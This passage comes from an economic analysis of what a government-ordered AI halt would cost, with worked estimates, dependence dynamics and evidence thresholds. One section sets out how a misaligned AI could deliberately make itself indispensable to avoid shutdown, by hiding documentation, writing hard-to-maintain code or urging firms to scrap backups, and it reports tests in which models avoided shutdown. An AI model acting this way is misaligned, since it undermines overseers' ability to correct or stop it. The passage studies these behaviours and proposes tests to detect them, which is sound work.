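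Even a central restart takes time. During the Microsoft outage, each server that dropped out pushed its work onto the others until they failed too. Microsoft's first repairs failed, and it then restored services in stages, checking each one, which was slower but kept the system stable. AI companies could face the same overload after a halt if millions of users sent a week's delayed work to data centres that were only partly running. They would probably have to limit use for several days, as in the earlier example of the retailer whose AI came back at half capacity.

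### How a deliberate halt would differ

A government could announce a halt in advance and choose the hour, whereas an accidental failure gives no warning. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, arrived just before Friday's working day in Europe.

Accidents also leave some systems running by chance. CrowdStrike's file did not affect computers that happened to be switched off, and most software companies suffered little because they run their cloud services on Linux. A halt order could instead include planned exemptions for the most critical services.

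After an accident, everyone involved wants the service back. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help CrowdStrike's customers, and Amazon and Google helped with repairs. During a halt, suppliers would have to keep the service off, and the government would need to stop customers from restoring it themselves. Insurance might also pay less, because policies that cover a supplier's accidental failure may not cover a government-ordered shutdown.

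The biggest difference from a software failure is probably that nobody would know when the AI was coming back. Suppose a translation agency loses $5,000 a day without AI, and can avoid the loss by hiring temporary staff for a month at $60,000. If it knows that the halt will last four days, it waits and loses $20,000. If it knows that the halt will last 30 days, it hires staff. If it doesn't know, and thinks the two lengths are equally likely, waiting would cost $85,000 on average, so it hires staff. In a four-day halt, that wastes $40,000. The agency spends $60,000 either way, compared with an average of $40,000 if the government had announced the length.

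Outlook users also had no firm date for the return of email, but they could reasonably expect it within a day or so. The $91 loss therefore comes from people who were mostly willing to wait. In a halt with no end date, firms would start replacing the AI sooner, and some would pay for staff or software they turned out not to need.

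## Adding the costs: a worked estimate for three halts

An estimator can add the separate costs of a halt into one total, as long as each loss is counted only once. The figures below are illustrative. No official body has produced or checked them, and several inputs are assumptions because nobody has measured the real values.

### The formula

$$C = \frac{Y}{365}\,s\,(1-f)(1-r)\,T \;+\; P \;+\; N V \;+\; F \;+\; R$$

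*C* is the total cost of the halt. The first term is the daily-output formula, applied here to the whole economy at once.

- *Y* is annual GDP and *T* is the length of the halt in days.
- *s* is the share of output that depends on the halted AI, and *f* is the part of that output the fallback can produce.
- *r* is recapture, net of what catching up costs. A firm that recovers $30,000 of work by paying $8,000 in overtime has recaptured $22,000.
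- *P* is the consumer surplus that people lose on personal use of AI.
- *N* is the number of excess deaths, after subtracting lives the halt saves, and *V* is the value of a statistical life.
- *F* is output lost through the financial system, for example when banks stop lending or households cut their spending.
- *R* is the cost of restarting, mainly the work people lose while services run below full capacity.

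### What to count only once

Suppose a halt stops a design firm from producing $10,000 worth of drawings. The firm pays $6,000 in wages to idle designers, refunds $2,000 to a client, and collects $3,000 from its insurer. The firm's value also falls by $10,000. Adding up all five figures gives $31,000, but society has lost only $10,000 worth of drawings. Six rules prevent this kind of error.

1. Leave out refunds and insurance payouts, which are transfers.

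2. Leave out falls in share prices. If a fall makes households spend less, the lost output goes in *F*.

3. Count either the worker's lost output or the employer's lost revenue. The employer pays wages out of revenue, so adding the two counts the same drawings twice.

4. Leave out AI suppliers' lost sales to businesses. The price of the drawings already covers what the design firm pays for AI.

5. Keep work use out of *P*. A designer who says she would need $200 to give up AI for a month may be thinking mostly of her job.

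6. Don't add the lost earnings of people who die, because the value of a statistical life is meant to cover the whole loss.

American regulators also keep transfers apart from costs. Equitable Growth (2023), a research organisation, objects that this can hide harm. For example, the government's analysis of its 2019 proposal to restrict food assistance listed billions of dollars in benefit cuts only as a transfer from poor households to the government. A 2023 revision of the federal guidance offered agencies a way to give more weight to poorer people's losses, but the White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An estimator can partly answer the objection by publishing the transfers in a separate table next to the total.

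### Inputs for a one-, seven- and thirty-day halt

The halt in this example cuts off every cloud-hosted general-purpose model in the United States, without notice or exemptions. Older machine learning, such as card-fraud filters, keeps running. In the low case, people lose only the time AI saves them. In the high case, all the work they now do with AI stops because it has no ready fallback.

*Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth* (Richter, 2026) puts US GDP in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $33.0 trillion, or $90.4 billion a day. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised the quarter's growth rate, but this changes the level of GDP by only about 0.1 percent.

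**Share of output lost.** AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours, by The FRED Blog's figures, but an hour saved seems to add less than an hour's worth of output. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, estimated that AI had raised the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1 percent when it was saving 1.4 percent of hours. Applying that ratio to 2.2 percent gives a low-case loss of 1.73 percent of output, or $1.56 billion a day.

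For the high case, the share is the 6.3 percent of hours in which people work with AI, or $5.7 billion a day. In another survey, AI users told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that AI directly supported about 20 percent of their work on average. If that holds for the 39.2 percent of workers who use AI in a given week, AI supports 7.8 percent of all work, which is a similar share. After ten days, firms in the high case have found people to do half of the stopped work, so a thirty-day halt costs as much as twenty days at the full daily cost.

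The high case overstates the loss of AI-assisted work that people do themselves. They report that 6.3 hours of this work would take them about 8.5 hours by hand, so most of it would continue. But the 6.3 percent leaves out unattended agents and embedded AI, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The recapture rates, meaning the shares of lost output that people later make up, are assumptions. In the low case, people make up 60 percent after a one-day halt, 40 percent after seven days and 20 percent after thirty. In the high case, they make up 40, 20 and 10 percent.

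The estimated consumer surplus of $183 billion a year, or about $15 billion in thirty days, includes work use. Halving the total to remove work use is a rough compromise. Excluding the 48.6 percent of users who use AI for work would also exclude their personal use, while counting the remaining users at the average value would overstate their loss, because people who use AI at work tend to value it more. After the adjustments for hypothetical answers described earlier, the loss is $0.17 billion a day in the low case and $0.37 billion in the high case. For a one-day halt, the low figure is halved again because some questions can wait.

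**Deaths.** The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year. No study has measured deaths from losing chatbots or drafting tools, so the low case assumes none. The high case uses the rate from the earlier example of slower ambulance dispatch, 0.35 deaths per million people per week, or 17 deaths a day in a country of about 340 million. That rate is about a seventieth of the one estimated for Spain's blackout.

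**Financial disruption.** Most trading programs would keep running, so the low case is zero. In the high case, households cut their spending at a rate of $90 billion a year, as in the earlier example of a $3 trillion loss on shares. That comes to $7.5 billion if shares stay down for a month after a seven-day halt, and $22.5 billion if they stay down for three months after a thirty-day halt. These figures are probably too high, because households usually adjust more slowly and some of the spending would have gone on things firms couldn't produce anyway.

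**Restart.** In the low case, services run at half capacity for one day, which costs half a day's output, or $0.8 billion. In the high case, they run at half capacity for two days, which costs a full day's output, or $5.7 billion. Recapture doesn't apply because staff are assumed to be already working overtime to clear the backlog from the halt.

The formula leaves out suppliers' lost profit on personal subscriptions, which is small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, or about $39 million a day. Spending is probably higher now, but profit is only part of it.

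### The three totals

For the seven-day halt, lost output in the low case is $1.56 billion × 7 days × 0.6, or $6.6 billion. In the high case it is $5.7 billion × 7 days × 0.8, or $31.9 billion. The 119 deaths in the high case cost 119 × $14.2 million, or $1.7 billion. The table gives all the results in billions of dollars, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Cost | 1 day, low | 1 day, high | 7 days, low | 7 days, high | 30 days, low | 30 days, high |
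|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 0.6 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 31.9 | 37.4 | 102.6 |
| Consumer loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Financial disruption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Restart | 0.8 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Total | 1.5 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 149.2 |

A one-day halt costs roughly $1.5 billion to $10 billion, a seven-day halt $9 billion to $50 billion, and a thirty-day halt $43 billion to $150 billion. Lost output in the thirty-day halt is 1.4 to 3.8 percent of what the country produces in that time.

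For the one-day halt, the restart costs more than the halt itself in both cases. If services ran at half capacity for a week, as in the earlier retailer example, the one-day total in the high case would rise from $9.7 billion to $24 billion.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the low case and raises one input at a time to its high value. Each figure is the increase in the total, in billions of dollars.

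| Input raised to its high value | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output lost | 3.7 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| Financial disruption | 0 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Recapture | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Deaths | 0.2 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Consumer loss | 0.3 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Length of restart | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The share of output lost has the largest effect on the estimate for every length of halt. In the seven-day halt, it adds more to the estimate than the other five inputs combined. The increases from changing each input separately add up to less than the gap between the two cases because some inputs multiply each other. Recapture, for instance, has a larger effect when more output is lost.

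The choice of GDP figure barely changes the estimate. UA.News' *US debt to external creditors exceeds GDP* puts output at just over $32.2 trillion for the four quarters to September 2026. Using that figure instead of the latest quarter's rate would lower estimated lost output by about 2 percent. The value of a statistical life also has little effect, as long as few people die. At $10 million instead of $14.2 million, deaths in the thirty-day high case would cost $5.1 billion instead of $7.2 billion.

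Deaths could matter far more than their place in the table suggests. At the rate estimated for Spain's blackout, about 1,260 Americans would die, at a cost of $18 billion. That rate is too high for a halt that leaves the power on, but nobody has measured the death rate in such a halt, and the cost estimate depends heavily on it.

Losses could also exceed the high case. If another 5 percent of output depends on products that call a hosted model and have no fallback, the loss would grow by $4.5 billion a day, and the seven-day total would rise from $49 billion to about $79 billion.

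### Adding older machine learning

A wider halt would also switch off the older machine learning in payments, logistics and the power grid. These systems perform steps that those services require, so the estimate needs separate inputs for them.

Consumer spending is 69 percent of the American economy, by Richter's figures. If people pay for half of it by card, about $31 billion of purchases a day go through card approval. If banks have fixed rules ready that approve 95 percent of that amount, $1.6 billion of purchases fail each day. If three-quarters of those customers pay another way or come back later, the lasting loss is $0.4 billion a day. If banks have no rules ready and half of all card purchases are lost, the loss is about $16 billion a day.

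Banks would probably not refuse every card for long. In the earlier example of a million payments a day, approving everything without screening would let through an extra $160,000 of fraud on $50 million of payments, or about 0.3 percent. That would be much cheaper than refusing all the payments, at least until criminals noticed the lack of screening.

For logistics, the nearest figure is RTI International's estimate that losing GPS would cost $1 billion a day, which may be too high for routing and delivery alone. For the grid, the estimate can reuse the 3 percent chance of a major blackout from the earlier example of expected deaths. A repeat of the 2003 blackout would cost $10.7 billion, plus $7.8 billion for about 550 deaths if New York's death rate applied to all 50 million people affected. Three percent of that total is about $0.6 billion.

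| Halt | High case, hosted models only | With older systems, bank rules ready | With older systems, banks need two weeks to rebuild rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10 billion | $12 billion | $27 billion |
| 7 days | $49 billion | $60 billion | $166 billion |
| 30 days | $149 billion | $192 billion | $404 billion |

Adding the older systems raises the cost by about a fifth to a third if rules are ready, and roughly triples it if they are not. An estimator should treat the last column as the cost of a badly prepared halt, since a government could avoid most of that cost by exempting payment systems or checking the banks' rules beforehand.

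### Comparison with measured failures

The totals for the one-day halt are close to the published estimates for fleet-wide failures, which were $5.4 billion for the CrowdStrike outage and about $7 billion for the Microsoft one.

The losses per user suggest that the high case is too high for a single day. About 63 million Americans use AI for work in a given week. The high case's loss of $5.7 billion is $90 for each of them, close to the $91 per day that Anderson estimated for each affected Microsoft user. But only 6 to 12 percent of Microsoft users lost output. The high case therefore implies that every weekly user of AI would lose about as much as an affected Microsoft user did. That is hard to believe, because most of them could work without AI.

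In the low case, lost output is $25 per user, or $10 if people make up 60 percent of the loss. The lower figure is close to the $8 per user per day implied by Anderson's total, but this is weak support because the match depends on the 60 percent assumption. The true cost of a one-day halt is probably nearer to $1.5 billion than to $10 billion, unless many businesses rely on hosted models that their workers never see.

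None of the software failures lasted long enough to check the seven- and thirty-day totals. RTI's estimate for a GPS outage comes to about $30 billion over thirty days, against $43 billion in the low case, but RTI's figure is also calculated rather than observed. The totals for the two longer halts depend heavily on how fast firms would find substitutes, and the German gas forecast suggests that managers tend to underestimate that speed.

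### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful data would show how much AI-assisted work staff could do without AI on the first day. Employers could measure this by switching AI off in a few departments for a day and comparing how much work they finished with the output of a similar department that kept using it. If the tests showed that staff could do three-quarters of that work, the seven-day high case would fall from $49 billion to about $21 billion.

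Such tests would miss hosted models built into other companies' products. AI suppliers know which business customers send them requests and could publish totals by industry, separating requests typed by people from those software sends automatically. Regulators would still have to ask the customers with the most automatic requests what happens when one goes unanswered.

Banks could test their fixed rules by running them alongside the AI on the same payments and recording which honest customers the rules would have refused. For the wider halt, that measurement alone would let researchers choose between the last two columns of the table above. Hospitals could keep a register of the AI they use in urgent care, so that researchers could replace the borrowed death rate with one based on the services patients would lose.

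A better survey of personal use would help less, because even removing all doubt about the consumer loss would narrow the thirty-day range by only about $6 billion out of $106 billion. The financial cost is a larger source of doubt, but no one can test it in advance, because it depends on whether investors expect the government to order another halt.

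## How dependence grows, and whether AI could deepen it on purpose

The totals for the three halts describe the American economy of late 2026. The same halts would probably cost more in later years, even if nobody tried to make them costlier. In the high case, a thirty-day halt reduces output by $103 billion. If the share of hours in which people work with AI grows by half, the loss is $154 billion. If firms also can no longer hand half of the stopped work to people after ten days, the loss is $231 billion.

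### How a firm loses its fallback

Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each settle 10 claims a day by hand. It adopts AI and then makes a series of changes, each of which saves or earns money.

| Change | Claims arriving each day | Claims the clerks could settle by hand | Share left unsettled in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI starts helping with claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| The insurer cuts 40 clerks | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |
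| Lower costs let it double its business | 2,000 | 600 | 70% |
| The remaining clerks become a fifth slower by hand | 2,000 | 480 | 76% |
| The insurer scraps its old claims software | 2,000 | None until it rebuilds the software | 100% at first |

Most research on dependence concerns lost skill, but the insurer's dependence comes more from cutting staff and growing its business. Because of that growth, the insurer's 100 clerks could settle only half of its claims even if it had kept them all and they had kept their skills. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process across an economy, in which AI sets the pace of work and firms then need more AI to keep up. It compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. The comparison fits a possible future better than the present, since most AI work still has a partial substitute.

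*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much work to route through people when the AI does it better. Involving people lowers output now but preserves skills the firm needs if the AI fails. A more reliable AI weakens that reason for involving them, though not always, because in the model people learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails. Workers can also take their skills to another employer, so the firm may not get the full return on preserving them. The paper reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it.

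A firm also has little reason to count its customers' losses. Suppose the old claims software costs $400,000 a year to maintain and would save the insurer $5 million in a month-long halt. Keeping it is worthwhile for the insurer only if it puts the chance of such a halt above 8 percent a year. If the software would also save customers $15 million, keeping it is worthwhile for society at any chance above 2 percent. Between 2 and 8 percent, the insurer has good reason to scrap software that is worth keeping for society.

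### Evidence that people lose skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting these growths in late 2021. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent, according to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

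*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several objections from critics. One is that the patients differed before and after. The later group contained more men, and doctors find more adenomas in men, so the recorded difference in sex can't explain the fall. Unrecorded differences could still matter, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking.

The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20 percent, almost the same as the drop in the main measure. Another objection is that this fall was not statistically significant, but the result is noisier and hardly contradicts the main one. It is more reassuring that the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

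A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Chance could easily explain that difference, though the margin of error still allows a fall to about 23 percent. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but they had gained an average of 17 months of practice in between, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

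Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to the first days of a halt, and the Norwegian result to the later months. Both studies are small, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the evidence of lost skill among doctors as a signal that needs testing.

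People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems than classmates without one, but scored lower once the tutor was removed. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice software engineers in which those with AI understood code less well and were worse at finding bugs.

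How people use AI seems to matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants who asked for AI help did worse after losing it, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. Their later performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that short experiments like this don't show a lasting loss of skill, and cites one that found none.

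Poor training makes a halt more dangerous gradually, as experienced staff retire. A firm could pass a switch-off test today because a few employees in their fifties can still work without AI, then fail the same test in ten years.

### Shared suppliers

Firms can also come to depend on the same few suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75 percent of financial firms were using AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17 percent in 2022. The three most-named suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers.

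Those are shares of mentions, so the supplier of a trivial tool counts as much as the supplier of one that approves payments. The figures are also two years old and cover one industry in one country. The Bank planned a new survey for 2026.

Concentration adds little to the cost of a complete halt, because every supplier stops anyway. It matters more when a government shuts down one company. If that company serves half of all banks, those banks all look for a replacement on the same morning, and the remaining suppliers may not have enough computers to serve them.

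A firm may not know how much its AI tools depend on the same suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, divides the generative-AI supply chain into hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications, according to A-Team Insight. A bank could buy a chatbot from one company and a document checker from another, and later learn that both use the same model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that firms have little control over changes suppliers make, often at short notice.

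Regulators can't yet measure dependence on AI well. The Financial Stability Board (2025) described its members' monitoring of AI as at an early stage, with data gaps and no standard categories. Finance is one of the most closely supervised industries, so the data elsewhere are probably worse.

### The argument that an AI could make itself indispensable

Ordinary business decisions explain everything described so far. Some researchers worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could also deepen dependence on purpose.

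The argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. A system trying to raise a firm's sales and one trying to prove theorems would both fail if somebody switched them off, so each has a reason to avoid it.

A system could avoid a shutdown by interfering with the switch, for example by copying itself elsewhere, but anyone who noticed would have a strong reason to shut it down at once. It would be safer for the system to make people depend on it, so that they are reluctant to use the switch. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons why dependence makes people reluctant. Removing the system damages other things that people value, which gives those people a reason to oppose its removal. A more damaging shutdown also raises the evidence bar, the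 probability of danger above which a halt is worth the damage it does.

The behaviour that would produce this dependence looks helpful. The system would do its work well and offer to take on the next task. It might write software that other programmers find hard to maintain, or keep what it learns about a firm in its own memory instead of in a manual. When the insurer asked how to cut costs, the system would recommend scrapping the $400,000 claims software that nobody had opened for two years. An honest consultant might well recommend the same, so the recommendation alone is almost no evidence of the system's goals.

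Companionship could work the same way. The forum post predicts that early pressure against unplugging AI will come perhaps as much from emotional as from economic dependence. This rests only on the author's judgement, but some chatbot users do turn down large sums to give up AI for a month.

### Dependence without intent

In 2025 a group of AI researchers described "gradual disempowerment", a process in which people lose influence over society without any AI seeking power. Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper. They use their growing wealth to influence governments and culture, which makes the replacement harder to resist. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work less, and so has less reason to listen to them.

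Dependence could grow even if AI obeys every order to stop. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes ways people could permanently lose control even if AI systems shut down when asked and never try to prevent it. The indispensability argument, by contrast, requires a system with a goal of its own and a plan for protecting that goal. Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar distinction in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect people to hand decisions to advanced AI partly because it cuts costs and competitors will do it if they don't, and they treat an AI's own drive for self-preservation as a separate reason.

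*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right to take them back and other ways to get the work done. Their disempowerment becomes permanent only if they lose those options.

### Reasons for doubt

Nobody appears to have documented an AI deliberately building society-wide dependence, and commercial incentives are enough to explain how dependence grows. A supplier earns more from a customer who can't leave, and the customer saves money by retiring what it no longer uses.

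Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Bostrom's thesis does not show that an AI would be dangerous without further assumptions. Staying switched on might help a system achieve one of its goals, but it may have others, including respect for what people want. Whether it would resist shutdown depends on what those goals are and how it weighs them. Thorstad challenges the claim that it is hard to design capable AI that would accept shutdown when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. That claim requires an even stronger assumption, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an AI might have.

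The indispensability argument depends on these assumptions and adds others. The system would have to foresee that dependence will protect it, then act on that over months or years. To affect a whole society, it would have to do so in thousands of firms, where separate copies may share no memory. But the argument doesn't require the system to disobey anyone, so tests of whether an AI obeys a shutdown order provide little evidence for or against it.

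In the most comprehensive of those tests, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 percent for its o3, but only to 72 percent for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2 percent. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down.

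Thorstad thinks these results mostly show that instructions need to be clear, which seems right for a task that gave the models no reason to stop working. But all of the named models date from 2025, and a short maths exercise can't show what a more capable system would do over a year inside a company. For now, commercial pressure better explains the dependence that exists. It is still worth testing whether AI deepens dependence on purpose, because the tests are cheap and the damage would be hard to undo later.

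### What would tell the two apart

Researchers could ask an AI model to advise many imaginary firms on whether to keep a backup, changing only what the backup would make easier to replace. The backup could help the firm switch to a rival company's model, move to a newer model from the same company, or replace unrelated software.

A model that training had biased towards its maker's sales should argue against the backup mainly when a rival would benefit. A model protecting its own operation should argue against it whenever the model itself would be replaced. If the advice is the same in all three versions, there is no sign of either motive. The experiment could miss a system that recognises the test, or one that would accept being replaced by a successor with the same goals.

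An AI's behaviour inside firms could also provide evidence that it is deepening dependence on purpose. Commercial incentives explain why an AI recommends cheaper options, but they explain less well why it would hide documentation or falsely report that a backup had failed a test.

A halt costs the same whether dependence grew by accident or an AI deepened it on purpose, because a retired backup is equally useless whoever recommended retiring it. But if an AI could deepen dependence on purpose, a firm should not trust the AI to list the functions that depend on it or to judge how well the staff managed without it.

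### Measuring dependence now

One way to tell whether dependence is growing is to measure how long a firm takes to switch each function to its fallback. If a bank took five minutes to switch a function last year and takes three hours this year, it has become more dependent even if it uses no more AI.

The second is how much work staff finish during a switch-off drill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines lost skill precisely, as the difference between how well people decide without AI after using it for a while and how well they would have decided if they had never had it. A drill could use this definition. Suppose a team completed 100 tasks a week before AI and completes 120 with it. During a drill a year later, it completes 90. If it would still have completed 100 without ever using AI, it has lost 10 through lack of practice,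 and a halt reduces its output by 30 tasks a week instead of 20.

Measuring this properly requires a comparable group that has never used AI, and such groups are disappearing. Firms that have not yet adopted AI for a task could measure how well people do it now, since they won't be able to get that baseline later.

The third measure is the share of functions with no tested fallback. It is better to publish this separately for functions that can be down for only a few hours, because the overall share can mislead. A hospital with tested fallbacks for all but two of its 40 functions could still be in danger if those two are stroke triage and drug checks. The closest published figure is from the Kiteworks survey, in which 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to stop an AI agent. Kiteworks had forecast 60 percent, according to ITPro. The survey figure is an imperfect substitute, since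 a firm that can turn its AI off may still have nothing to replace it. Kiteworks sells security software, so it gains from alarming results.

### Ways to hold the cost down, and what they cost

No published study appears to price the main remedies, so the figures below are illustrative.

The claims-handling company in the earlier example lost $17,000 in a one-day halt, so a full-day drill without AI would cost it about that much. Testing a tenth of the staff would cost about $1,700 but wouldn't show whether the company could find enough overtime for everyone. For the United States, a one-day drill covering a representative 1 percent of the economy might cost $15 million to $100 million, based on the one-day totals. That is small compared with the uncertainty it could remove, since the thirty-day totals differ by $106 billion. Drills are still easier than a real halt, because customers and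 temporary workers aren't also dealing with everyone else's halt. Hospitals should test staff on old or duplicate cases so that no patient waits longer.

Singh and colleagues list methods that institutions already use to keep staff in practice, such as AI-free settings and rules that workers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

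Regular practice without AI can reduce output by a surprising amount. The insurer's 60 clerks each settle about 33 claims a day with AI, compared with 10 by hand, so a clerk who works without AI one day a month settles about 280 fewer claims a year. In a thirty-day halt, a clerk who had kept the skill could settle at most 210. If the chance of a halt is 5 percent a year, the practice is worthwhile only if a claim settled during a halt is worth about 27 times as much as an ordinary one. Reading a stroke scan during a halt may be worth that much more than usual, but settling a claim for a cracked windscreen is not.

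If one day a year were enough to keep the skill, the claim would need to be worth only a little over twice as much. That makes it worth finding out how much practice people need, and the Norwegian result gives some hope that they need little.

An insurer that spends $1 million a year on AI could send a tenth of its requests to a second supplier that charges 20 percent more. This would add $20,000 a year, plus the cost of testing every update twice. The second supplier would protect the insurer well against an order aimed at one company, as switching did for the retailer, but not if the order stops a cloud company that both suppliers depend on.

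A model that the firm runs on its own computers would stay available under more kinds of halt order, but the firm has to pay for computers that it may rarely use. According to A-Team Insight, the FSB sees open-weight models as a partial remedy for concentration but warns that models that reason at length can be expensive to run. Small firms may be unable to afford any of this, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that they are also the most likely to depend on the same few models.

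A government could stage a halt by switching off AI for work that can wait, such as drafting, several days before payment approval and hospital triage. If ten days' notice cut the national loss from a thirty-day halt by a third, as it did for the retailer, it would save about $34 billion of output in the high case.

Staging the halt keeps a dangerous system running for longer. If the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of doing $10 trillion of harm, ten more days cost $10 billion on average, and staging is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they cost $100 billion, and the government should shut everything down at once. Firms that had already run drills would lose less in either case, because they would need less notice.

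Few firms will do enough of this unprompted, since much of the benefit goes to their customers. Financial regulators have begun to push them to do more. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, including plans for business continuity and for dependence on a few suppliers, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). PYMNTS reports that a committee of the British Parliament has urged the government to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers to the financial system, which would give regulators more power to supervise them.

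## How the cost of a halt changes the evidence needed to order one

A government that can halt AI at little cost can act on fairly weak evidence of danger. The more a halt would cost, the stronger the evidence has to be, and a halt could cost so much that no evidence would justify it. A short formula gives the strength of evidence required.

### The formula

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the harm it would do, *r* the share of that harm a halt would prevent, and *C* the cost of the halt. Without a halt, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, society pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The halt is worth ordering when

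$$C + p(1-r)L < pL, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose a halt costs $100 billion, within the range of the thirty-day estimate, and would prevent half of a $2 trillion harm, which is slightly less than *The Loss of Control Playbook* estimates for AI seizing energy supplies. To justify the halt, officials would need to think the danger at least 10 percent likely, which is $100 billion divided by $1 trillion. If growing dependence on AI makes the same halt five times as expensive, the required probability rises to 50 percent. If the halt costs more than $1 trillion, officials shouldn't order it even if they are certain of the danger, because it would cost more than the harm it prevents.

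The probability needed to justify a halt is far lower if the danger threatens everyone's life. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. A $100 billion halt that prevented half of that loss would be worth ordering if the danger had a probability of at least about 0.006 percent, or 1 in 17,000. The table keeps *r* at one half throughout, although a one-day halt would probably prevent less than half of the loss.

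| Cost of the halt | Comparable estimate | Bar for $2 trillion of harm | Bar for a threat to every American life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | One day, high case | 1% | 1 in 170,000 |
| $50 billion | Seven days, high case | 5% | 1 in 34,000 |
| $100 billion | Thirty days, between the low and high cases | 10% | 1 in 17,000 |
| $400 billion | Thirty days, including older systems, with banks unprepared | 40% | 1 in 4,300 |
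| $500 billion | None | 50% | 1 in 3,400 |

The formula compares a halt with doing nothing, but officials usually have milder options. Suppose slowing a model down would cost $5 billion and prevent 40 percent of the $2 trillion loss. A full halt would then prevent only another 10 percent, or $200 billion, for an extra $95 billion. It would be worth choosing over the slowdown only if the probability of the loss were above 47.5 percent.

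Some critics think much cheaper measures would achieve most of what a halt would. According to The Indian Express (2026), Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, blames the Hugging Face breach on the badly engineered sandbox, or sealed environment, in which OpenAI was testing its agents. If he is right, better sandboxes would prevent many such incidents, and a halt would add little benefit.

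### Jones on how much to spend

The best-known attempt to weigh AI's existential risk against money is the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

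He then uses his model to calculate what share of GDP people should spend each year on reducing the risk until the danger has passed. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

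Spending is worthless in some cases. Jones shows that the best share is zero when

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

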